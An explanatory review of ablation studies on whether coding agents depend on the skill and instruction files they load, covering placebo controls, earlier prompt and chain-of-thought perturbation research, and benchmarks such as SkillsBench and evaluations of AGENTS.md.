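# Do AI agents use the skill and instruction files they load? Tests that remove, replace, shuffle or alter the text

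## What agents load, and what it means to use it

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and lets the model work in turns. At each turn the model receives text called its context, which contains the standing instructions, the request, and the work so far. The model produces an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next turn. Most of the agents in this research write software. They take a goal in ordinary language, break it into smaller tasks, and edit or run code with little human help.

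Developers steer these agents largely by writing text that is added to the model's context, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Some of this text describes a project, and some sets out a procedure for one kind of job. Agents may also store records of their own earlier runs, or lessons drawn from them. An agent's skill store is the collection of skill files, rules and written lessons available to it. Anyone can read the store, but it is a reliable guide to how the agent will behave only if the text changes what the agent does. Researchers check this with ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a system and measure the effect.

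### Instruction files and skill files

An instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds facts and rules for one project. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents and reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The site's sample file gives commands for installing, starting and testing a project, then a few style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Its content analysis found test procedures in 75.9% of files and implementation details in 70.8%, but security requirements in only 14.8%. The median file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 485 words long.

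Coding agents load instruction files before they start work. OpenAI's Codex reads them once per run. According to *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, OpenAI's guide, Codex joins the files from the project's top folder down to the current one, skips empty files, and stops adding files once the total reaches a limit (32 KiB by default). Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt (the program's own opening instructions to the model). Anthropic describes the content as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow it, especially if the instructions are vague or conflicting.

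A skill file holds a written procedure that an agent can load when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 and made it an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the file is called SKILL.md and starts with the skill's name and a short description, followed by the body. Larger skills include additional files. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a skill's contents into metadata indicating when the skill applies, the procedure, supplementary material such as templates and scripts, and guidance on checking the result.

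Skill files load on demand. At startup, the program puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context. If the model judges a skill relevant, it opens SKILL.md, which loads the whole body into the context. Other files load only if the model opens them too. Codex works in much the same way, but according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, it limits the list of skills to about 2% of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). Experimenters need to know about this limit because Codex shortens the descriptions when many skills are installed, and may leave some skills off the list when there are very many.

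In Claude Code, a loaded skill body stays in the context for the rest of the session, and the program does not re-read the file on later turns. If someone edits a skill during a session, the agent may therefore still be working from the old text. Anthropic recommends running each test prompt in a fresh session with the skill, and again with the skill disabled.

Here is an invented skill for writing release notes, the list of changes that accompanies a new version of a program:

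```
---
name: release-notes
description: Use when writing release notes for a new version.
---
# Release notes
1. List every change merged since the last version tag.
2. Sort the changes into Added, Changed and Fixed.
3. Write one sentence per change, naming the affected command.
Write clearly and keep the reader in mind.
End the file with the footer code RN-7Q4.
```

The numbered lines are steps in a fixed order. "Write clearly" is general advice that a capable model would probably follow without a file. The footer code, RN-7Q4, is an arbitrary convention. Nothing about release notes requires it, so it would not appear in the agent's default behavior, which is what the agent does on the same task without an instruction on the point.

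### From the store to the result

Between a file in the store and a difference in the finished work lie several steps, and text can drop out at each of them. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, separates five levels. Applied to the release-notes skill, they come to this:

- **Available:** the skill's name and description appear in the list that the model sees, or the file sits in a library that the agent can search.
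- **Retrieved:** a search or ranking step returns the skill for the current task.
- **Loaded:** the body, with its steps and its footer code, enters the context.
- **Followed:** the agent's later actions accord with the body, by whatever criterion a study adopts.
- **Reflected in the outcome:** the result differs in success, cost, time or risk.

Zhang calls following "use", but that word also has a stricter, causal sense. The levels are a reading aid and do not form a fixed sequence. For example, an agent that sees every description from the start can pick a skill without searching. A description can also affect the work directly. A model that reads "Use when writing release notes" may think of writing some, even if it never opens the skill.

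Agents can leave installed skills entirely unread. In *Cortex*, a tool that tests additions to Claude Code's skills and rules, Giampieri (2026) counted how often Claude Haiku 4.5 opened newly written skills. When the skills were listed on every turn, the agent opened none of them in 198 attempts at a task. When Claude Code listed skills only after the agent started working with matching files, there were 28 openings in 66 attempts. The counts come from one small model and mostly from a repository built for the study, so the rates may not apply to other agents.

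Agents also don't always use the text they load. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) gave models a search tool that put the full text of the three best-matching skills into the context. On three sets of 80 short Python tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 received skill text in 97.5% to 100% of tasks, but only 15% to 19% of its answers contained a recognizable name or code pattern from that text. The measure is crude, since a skill can shape an answer without leaving a recognizable phrase, and a phrase can match by chance. Even so, a retrieval log for these runs would have shown skill text loaded in nearly every task.

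*SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates finding the right skill from the quality of the skill. It runs each task with no skill, with skills that a person picked as most relevant, and with a whole library from which the agent's own mechanism must choose. The gap between the hand-picked and automatic conditions measures what the agent loses by having to find the right skill itself.

### Use as causal dependence

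An agent uses a text, in the causal sense, if it would have acted differently with different content in the text. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to agents that store experience from earlier tasks. They alter the stored text and count it as used only if the agent's behavior changes significantly.

Saying that an agent used a file is a stronger claim than saying it opened the file. The trace, the full record of an agent's actions and outputs in one run, can prove that a file loaded without showing whether it affected what the agent did. Anthropic likewise tells its users that a skill triggering shows only that Claude found it.

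An agent's work can also match a skill file without depending on it. If a skill says to sort release notes under Added, Changed and Fixed, an agent that does so might well have chosen those headings anyway, because they are a common convention. A skill can also affect the work in ways that don't match its instructions and that its writer probably didn't intend. Dong and colleagues confirmed 125 cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill but passed with no skill or a different one. In 86 of them, the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out, often when using a skill that looked relevant.

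Nobody can rerun the same moment with different text, and a model's output varies from run to run, so experiments compare averages. Zhang writes μ for the expected outcome over many runs of one task under one configuration. The outcome is often the pass rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes an automatic check. With placebo text, meaning irrelevant text of the same length and format as the real file, the effect of having a skill splits into two parts:

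μ(real) − μ(nothing) = [μ(real) − μ(placebo)] + [μ(placebo) − μ(nothing)]

The first bracket is the content effect and the second is the presence effect. They can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks with no skill, 52% with placebo text and 60% with the real skill. Deleting the skill doesn't change the pass rate, because its content adds the eight points that the presence of extra text takes away. A skill can also raise the pass rate by ten points when placebo text would have raised it by the same ten, in which case the content effect is zero.

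### One skill under eight interventions

The table shows the usual interventions applied to the release-notes skill. Every row except the first keeps the original name and description, so that the agent has the same reason to open the file.

| Intervention | What the agent can load | What the contrast with the original isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Nothing; the skill is also missing from the list | The effect of the whole skill, description included |
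| Emptied | The heading "Release notes" with no lines under it | The instructions, as opposed to the frame around them |
| Filled with symbols | `#&%# &%#& %#&%` and so on, to the original length | Words, as opposed to a block of characters |
| Replaced by irrelevant text of equal length | "1. Count every stapler left in the third-floor cupboard. 2. Sort the staplers into Large, Small and Broken. 3. Write one label per stapler, naming the responsible department. Work quietly and keep the corridor in order. Close the cupboard with the door code ST-2K9." | The content effect: these instructions, as opposed to any readable instructions |
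| Shuffled | The same lines, with the steps in the order 3, 1, 2 | The order of the steps |
| Corrupted | "1. List every footer merged since the last affected sentence," and similar damage to the other steps | The correctness and coherence of the details |
| Swapped for another skill | A different writer's release-notes skill, which groups changes by author | This procedure, as opposed to another for the same job |
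| Footer code changed | The original, with RN-2M8 in place of RN-7Q4 | The influence of that one line |

Whether emptying text differs from removing it depends on the setup. Zhao and colleagues empty the memory by deleting the stored examples but keeping the sentence that introduces them, which is a different experiment from removing both. For an AGENTS.md file in Codex, emptying and removing are the same because Codex skips empty files.

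*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compares data-science skills with an office-supply skill in the same wrapper and layout, matched to within 1% in length. The paper calls the office-supply text a control rather than a harmless placebo, because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. If they make the agent's work worse, the real skill will look better by comparison than it is.

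Shuffling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss text that the model did use. A model that sees "write one sentence per change" before "list every change" can put the steps back in order and produce a result that looks the same, even though it relied on every word.

Swapping a skill for another one picks up effects that removing it misses. Dong and colleagues found 87 of their 125 failures by comparing a skill with another for the same job. The 87 exclude any failures that the comparison with no skill also caught.

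How a skill is loaded affects all eight rows. In the data-science study, the experimenters put the skill in every prompt, so the results concern only the text. Dong and colleagues let the agent choose whether to open the skill, as it would in ordinary work, so a difference between two skills can come partly from how often the agent opens each one.

### When nothing changes

Suppose someone alters the release-notes skill, runs the agent again, and gets the same result. There are at least four explanations for this, so it isn't enough to conclude that the agent does not use the skill. The explanations have different consequences for anyone editing the store.

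The agent may never have loaded the text. The trace usually shows whether it did, and Claude Code and Codex can both report which instruction files they read. Long sessions need a second check, because when Claude Code summarizes a conversation to free up space, it keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill (a token is a word or part of a word), with a combined limit of 25,000 tokens, and may drop older skills altogether.

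Text can also load and have no influence. This is the finding people usually have in mind, but it is hard to establish by reading the agent's answers. Cho and Park had a model label 45 runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved a skill and failed a task that it had solved without skills. In 29 of them, the labeler saw no clear sign of the skill in the answer, even though the outcome had changed. The extra text may have done harm without visibly shaping the answer, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The labels can't be used to determine which. Human checkers also agreed only modestly on the detailed labels, though they reached 84% agreement on whether the answer engaged with the skill at all.

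A third possibility is that the text repeated what the model already does. Deleting "Write clearly and keep the reader in mind" will probably change nothing, because the model does this by default. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose conventions appeared only in one skill, and found that supplying this skill was decisive only where the model lacked the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues similarly explain that altering the stored experience had little effect on some question-answering tasks because the models already knew enough to answer. Such an instruction can still be worth keeping, because it may change the behavior of a model with different defaults.

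Finally, the measure may be too coarse. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent passed with both skill setups but took more time and used more tokens with one of them. In each case, time, tokens or both more than doubled. A pass rate counts each of these pairs as no change. For the release notes, an agent would pass a check that the file exists and contains three headings with the original skill, the shuffled one and quite possibly no skill. That check would also miss the switch from RN-7Q4 to RN-2M8, which a search of the last line would catch.

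## Earlier tests on prompts, examples and written reasoning

From 2021 onwards, well before skill files existed, researchers rewrote the task descriptions they gave language models, put wrong labels on worked examples and altered the models' written reasoning. The early results suggested that the meaning of the text hardly mattered. Later work showed that how much it matters depends a good deal on the model and on what other information it has.

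### Misleading task descriptions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models treat a task description as an instruction. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote over 30 templates, each a fixed wording with gaps for the two sentences, and finished them before the evaluation so they couldn't pick wordings to suit the result. Some templates described the task properly, some asked for a different task, some put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, and a few added no words.

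They fine-tuned most of the models on these templates, adjusting each model's internal weights using between 4 and 256 labeled examples, and then measured accuracy on new sentence pairs. GPT-3, by far the largest model in the study at 175 billion parameters, got 16 examples in its prompt instead.

The table gives median accuracies for two of the models. ALBERT is small, with 235 million parameters. T0++ has 11 billion and is instruction-tuned, meaning its developers had already trained it on many other tasks phrased as instructions.

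| Added text | ALBERT, 32 examples | T0++, no examples | T0++, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that…?") | 70.2% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Related but wrong task ("Can that be paraphrased as…?") | 65.2% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| Unrelated task ("Is this French?") | 70.8% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Irrelevant remark ("Single-family zoning is bad for American cities.") | 72.9% | 50.9% | 82.7% |
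| None | 63.2% | 62.3% | 75.1% |

Once they had examples to learn from, all the models in the study did about as well with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. GPT-3's medians were further apart than most (65.3% against 61.0%), but Webson and Pavlick ran each template only once on it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most models did learn significantly better from proper instructions than from at least one of the two kinds of misleading template, though which kind varied by model.

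The models usually did much worse without the added text, so there was a clear presence effect. There was almost no content effect. Some of the presence effect came from punctuation. Like the proper instructions, the irrelevant templates put the second sentence in quotation marks and ended with a question mark. Removing these marks from the irrelevant templates substantially lowered the accuracy of ALBERT and a smaller T0 model.

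Webson and Pavlick varied the template and the answer words separately, using 13 sets of answer words, and found that the answer words mattered far more. With ALBERT's best template and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. The smaller T0 model also learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with yes-or-no answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the answers. A person would presumably find the proper instruction easier, since they would only have to learn which animal stands for which answer.

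When given no examples, most models barely beat chance, so only the instruction-tuned ones could be compared. The smaller T0 model did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions, while T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of template. But T0++ still scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, about the same as with one of the proper instructions. A model that was judging grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

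In the two T0++ columns, proper instructions beat irrelevant remarks by 31 points without examples, but by only half a point with 16 examples. The wording probably mattered so little after fine-tuning because the examples had taught the model the task.

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Two years later, they and others tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), giving each online participant one test item without feedback. People who saw an irrelevant remark ignored it and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, much as the models did. For the misleading instructions, the experimenters chose sentence pairs on which the two possible tasks had opposite answers, so that each answer showed which task the participant was doing. People did what the instruction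 asked, while T0++ and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep judging whether the second sentence followed. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but varied a lot from one instruction to another.

This weakens the 2021 argument about irrelevant text, because a careful reader would also do well despite an irrelevant remark. The argument about misleading text still holds for the older models.

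### Wrong labels on worked examples

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked the same kind of question about examples in the prompt. A typical prompt contained 16 inputs with their labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new input. They tested six language models, each run in two ways, on up to 26 datasets, comparing correct labels with randomly drawn ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, and the models generally still did better than with no examples.

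Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist, and how to lay out an answer. Apparently, the models could already match reviews with labels.

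Random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows its examples, because they contain no alternative rule to follow. With two possible labels, about half are also correct by chance. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead flipped every label, marking positive reviews in the prompt negative and negative ones positive, and scored the answers against the true labels. Accuracy falls below 50% if the model follows the flipped examples and stays the same if it ignores them.

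Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels on tasks they could otherwise do. Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds for random labels, but it doesn't show that models in general ignore how examples pair inputs with labels.

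In tests by Wei and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were better at picking up an arbitrary convention but worse at accepting one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. When all the labels were flipped, PaLM, a Google model, followed them often enough that its accuracy on the original labels fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell further below 50% than random guessing would explain. But with "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. If agents behave similarly, they should follow an arbitrary instruction, such as adding the footer code RN-7Q4, more readily than one that reverses a common practice.

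### A phrase whose meaning mattered

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, borrowed Webson and Pavlick's categories and got a very different result. They started the model's answer with a short phrase and let the model continue. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 17.7% with no phrase to 78.7% with "Let's think step by step".

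Irrelevant phrases didn't help. The three tested scored between 13.1% and 17.5%, with "Abrakadabra!" at 15.5%. The four misleading phrases scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. One of them, an instruction to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer, scored 18.7%. That score is hard to interpret because a model that followed the instruction would also score low.

The content effect here is around 60 points, but a phrase can work without being a full instruction. The single word "First," reached 77.3%, while "The answer is after the proof" reached only 45.7%. The successful phrases all seem to get the model to write out intermediate steps. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, the model answered with a single word, so no template could have helped in this way.

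Kojima and colleagues also tried worked examples from the wrong task. Matching examples with written reasoning raised MultiArith accuracy to 88.2%, but examples from a set of common-sense questions raised it only to 27.0%. The common-sense examples did better on a multiple-choice algebra test, where accuracy was 31.9% with them, 39.0% with matching examples and 22.4% with none. The common-sense questions were also multiple-choice, so their examples at least showed the right form of answer.

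### Tampering with a model's own reasoning

The steps that a model writes before its answer look like an explanation of that answer, and people would like to rely on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, checked whether the answer depends on them. They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason through questions from eight multiple-choice tests, and then interfered in four ways:

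- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had another model reword the beginning and let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole text with rows of dots.

The reasoning mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On three tests of school-level science, it changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Inserting mistakes produced almost the same ranking of tasks. Dots didn't improve accuracy over answering straight away, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come simply from having more text before the answer. Rewording the reasoning also made almost no difference, which suggests that the model relied on the content and not the exact wording.

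The results for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, show that accuracy alone can hide how much a model relies on its reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet AQuA was the only test where the answers depended more on the reasoning. Reasoning often changed the model's answers on LogiQA, but it made about as many wrong as it corrected.

A more capable model can also depend less on the text. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer confidently without the reasoning. They caution that they had no independent way to see how the model arrived at its answers, so their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithful reasoning but can't prove that reasoning is faithful.

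The models in that study wrote about four sentences per question. Later models, trained to reason, write much more and often correct themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine such models. They used only problems that all nine could solve, 600 of them in mathematics. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning, they inserted text such as random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, an invented mathematical fact or a faulty step. They had the model continue eight times from each altered text.

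In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early damage did more harm than late damage. The inserted text also affected the reasoning in ways that a pass rate alone would mostly have missed. Recovering from noise or misleading material could make the reasoning more than three times as long, and often involved phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

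Rewording was harmless in 2023 but now lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that the rewritten text had fewer expressions of doubt, and that the models then checked less and wrote shorter reasoning. Rewording a text can therefore change what a model does next even when the meaning stays the same.

These reasoning texts are also repetitive, which makes it hard to tell what any single step contributes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted, reworded or replaced one step at a time. All three interventions had very similar results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Deleting one line of a skill file could likewise have no effect if another line implies it.

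*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this method to agents. It replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with one that contradicts it, reruns the agent from that point, and compares the final answers. The agent generates all later steps anew, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The experimenter would need to rerun the agent from the unaltered step as well to measure how much.

### Placebo thoughts in an early agent

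ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, uses worked examples in the prompt to show a model how to alternate between written thoughts and actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) altered these examples in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* to find out what made the method work. Their agents played AlfWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. Each prompt had two examples of the same kind of task the agent had to solve.

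In the placebo version, the thoughts in the examples contained a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. Another version reversed the order of the steps within each thought. A third kept the thoughts intact but took both examples from a different kind of task. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed.

| Model | Original examples | Placebo thoughts | Reversed thoughts | Examples of another task |
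|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41% | 42.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 30% | 50% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance doesn't come from the content of the thoughts. Their results for the three OpenAI models fit this reasonably well, but Claude Opus, the best performer with the original examples, lost nearly half its successes when given placebo thoughts. GPT-4 and Claude Opus each attempted only 60 tasks, so GPT-4's gain of about eight tasks could well be chance. Claude Opus's loss of about sixteen is less likely to be.

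The placebo may also have helped the models, since Verma and colleagues took the idea for it from Kojima and colleagues, who found that a similar phrase raised accuracy by 61 points. Verma and colleagues also changed only the thoughts in the examples. Every action was still there, from opening a cabinet to putting down the bottle, so an agent could copy the procedure from the actions alone. The experiment shows that some models could do without the thoughts when they had the actions, but it can't show whether they would have needed the thoughts without the actions.

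The last column shows the study's clearest result. All four agents failed almost completely when given examples of a different task, even though the tasks share the same game and many of the same actions. The agents depended heavily on having a matching procedure to imitate, and the wrong examples don't seem to have been harmful in themselves. When the prompt contained examples of all six kinds of task, including the right one, the three models that could fit it into their context did about as well as with the original prompt.

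### What carries over to skill files

The 2021 result is the least safe to apply to today's agents. Webson and Pavlick mostly fine-tuned models on labeled examples, so the models could learn the task from the examples as well as from the instructions. An agent that loads a skill file usually has no such examples, and the file is its only source for an arbitrary convention like the footer code. The results for T0++ without examples and for GPT-4 also suggest that instruction-tuned models became more sensitive to what an instruction means.

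But an agent often does have other sources. The user's request states the goal, and the project's existing files show how earlier work looked. An agent that gets an irrelevant file can fall back on these, much as people in the 2023 study fell back on judging whether one sentence followed from the other. This is one reason to expect that even random rule files may do a coding agent little harm. For the same reason, testing with a conflicting instruction is more informative than testing with an irrelevant one, provided that following the instruction visibly changes the result, as it did with flipped labels but not random ones.

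The length of the task also matters. A one-word answer can show very little of an instruction's effect, and in a yes-or-no task a model that disregards the instruction is still right about half the time. An agent may take dozens of actions, and a skill could change any of them. The agent also gets feedback after each action, so it can recover from a bad instruction, as the reasoning models recovered from inserted errors, although this takes extra steps. But feedback doesn't correct every mistake. An agent writing release notes will notice if a command fails, but it won't find anything in the project that shows it used the wrong footer code.

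## Removing skill and instruction files

The most direct way to find out whether an agent depends on a file is to delete it and run the agent again. An experimenter chooses a set of tasks with automatic checks and runs the agent on each task several times with the file and several times without it. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same working environment, apart from the file, and uses the same model, request, tools and time limit. For each task, the experimenter subtracts the pass rate without the file from the pass rate with it. The average of these differences over all the tasks is the estimated effect of the file.

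Subtracting the pass rate without the file from the pass rate with it on each task keeps the task's difficulty out of the result, since a hard task lowers both rates. The difference, μ(real) − μ(nothing), combines the content effect with the presence effect, and separating them requires a test with placebo text. Someone deciding whether to keep a file may not need to separate them. Deleting a skill can also remove scripts stored in its folder, so an agent that did better with the skill may have run a script and followed very little of the text.

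### Forbidding a skill instead of deleting it

In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider could reconstruct a company's secret skill by watching its agent work. An outsider has no access to the company's files and can't delete the skill, so the researchers sent the agent each request twice, once unchanged and once preceded by an instruction such as "Do not use any skills". They call the runs with this instruction "skill-disabled", but the skill stays installed.

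Telling the agent not to use skills changes more than whether it reads the skill being tested. The model may react to the extra sentence in some other way, for example by taking a simpler approach overall. The ban also covers the other installed skills, including any that would have helped. The tested skill's name and description remain in the list, where they can still influence the work. The agent could also open the skill despite the ban, so the experimenter has to check the trace.

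Deletion is therefore the cleaner test of whether an agent depends on a skill. Where only a ban is possible, adding the sentence that bans the skill to the start of requests to an agent with no skills would be a partial check, because any change there would come from the sentence alone.

### Skills for specialized tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each skill had to cover a general class of problem, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task. The study tested 18 combinations of model and agent program, running each task three times in each condition. Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

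The program around the model affected the gain. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. The starting point matters too, because an agent that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much of the gap to a perfect score the skills closed:

(pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

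In OpenHands, GPT-5.5's score rose from 51.5% to 67.3% and MiniMax M2.7's from 18.1% to 34.9%. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but GPT-5.5 closed 32.6% of its gap to 100%, while MiniMax M2.7 closed 20.5%.

The gain varied widely across tasks. The ten tasks that benefited most improved by 67 points on average and accounted for nearly half of the total gain. On one intrusion-detection task, agents never passed without the skill and passed 81.5% of the time with it. Another 13 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 runs, so chance could explain any one of these drops. But Li and colleagues found recurring causes for the drops in the traces. Some skills led agents into needlessly heavy procedures or replaced a better approach that the agents would have taken by default. Others directed agents to a solver that they couldn't debug.

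A typical skill on a typical task may improve results by less than 16.6 points, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. They also didn't test placebo text of equal length, and they acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the extra context alone. In three configurations, agents wrote their own skills before attempting each task and did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills, so skill-like text alone isn't enough to improve results. However, this isn't a clean substitute for a placebo, because some agents never found the skills they had written, and the writing took effort away from the task.

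A much smaller removal test measured the quality of the work as well as success. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn interface designs into working websites, then reran three tasks with a one-line description in place of the skill file. Three models rated how the agents had worked, on a scale of 1 to 5. The skill raised the average score by 0.87 for Codex, 0.15 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Only two of the seven runs without the skill produced a site ready to deploy.

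Gupta and Chandwani call the test underpowered. Each agent had only two or three runs, so the differences between agents could easily be chance. The scoring also favors the skill, because the judges graded the same stages of work that the skill recommends. An agent that built a good site another way could lose marks.

### Instruction files that change the work but not the result

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for instruction files. It tested four combinations of model and coding agent on bug fixes and feature requests from real Python projects. Of these tasks, 300 came from popular projects that had no instruction file, so a model generated one. Another 138 came from lesser-known projects with instruction files written by their developers, so the developers' file could be compared with a generated file and with none. In the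 table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the file had no effect.

| Tasks | File | Change in pass rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, popular projects | Generated | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| 138, lesser-known projects | Generated | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| 138, lesser-known projects | Developers' own | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |

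None of these changes in pass rate is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about four points.

The files changed what the agents did. With a file present, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more of the project, and used its own tools more often. They called uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This difference probably overstates the file's influence, because the projects whose files mention uv are presumably the ones that use it. Comparing the same tasks with and without a file gives better evidence, and the agents also used uv and project-specific tools more in that comparison when they had a file.

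So the agents used the instruction files in the causal sense, even though the pass rate hardly changed. Someone who saw only the pass rates could wrongly conclude that agents ignore AGENTS.md. The extra testing and searching cost money but turned few failures into passes. Most of the generated files included a project overview, but it didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found little effect on pass rates. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python projects, and each agent ran each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions. Khatri deleted AGENTS.md from the project in every condition, then gave the agent nothing, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages it could open when it wanted. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs with nothing and 55.6% in both other conditions.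 Codex passed 58.8% with nothing, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the topic pages.

The study is too small to rule out a useful effect. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. On most tasks, the agent either passed every run or failed every run, whatever the condition. The results for the topic pages are also hard to interpret, because that condition changed both the content and how it was supplied. For two of the projects, the topic pages contained 10 to 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md.

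One of the three projects had an AGENTS.md file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run with no file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a topic page. These averages come from very few tasks, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Still, an agent that follows the warning would be expected to start the full suite less often, and pass rates don't measure that.

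### Whether the agent could have known anyway

Skills added 16.6 points on SkillsBench, but instruction files added almost nothing in the other two studies. The most likely reason is that the files differ in how much information they contain that the agent couldn't get elsewhere.

The skills behind the ten largest gains on SkillsBench contained details that a model can't easily work out from the request, such as scripts with tested settings, quirks of particular data sources, and exact requirements for the output format. Consistent with this, gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7), followed by software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues attribute this difference to training data, which cover programming and mathematics better than specialized scientific procedures.

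An instruction file, by contrast, mostly describes a project that the agent can read for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the project's other documentation after generating the file. Without that documentation, generated files raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average instead of lowering it, and they did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, similar to the 2.4-point difference that wasn't significant in the main experiment. But it fits the idea that the generated files repeated what agents could already find in the documentation.

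Khatri read the failed runs that had come closest to passing and found that they failed on programming details. In one, the agent wrote a whole optimization step but introduced a bug. In another, it knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. No general fact about the project would have prevented these mistakes. Khatri then ran two such tasks 36 times across both agents and all three conditions, and neither the file nor the topic pages ever improved on supplying nothing.

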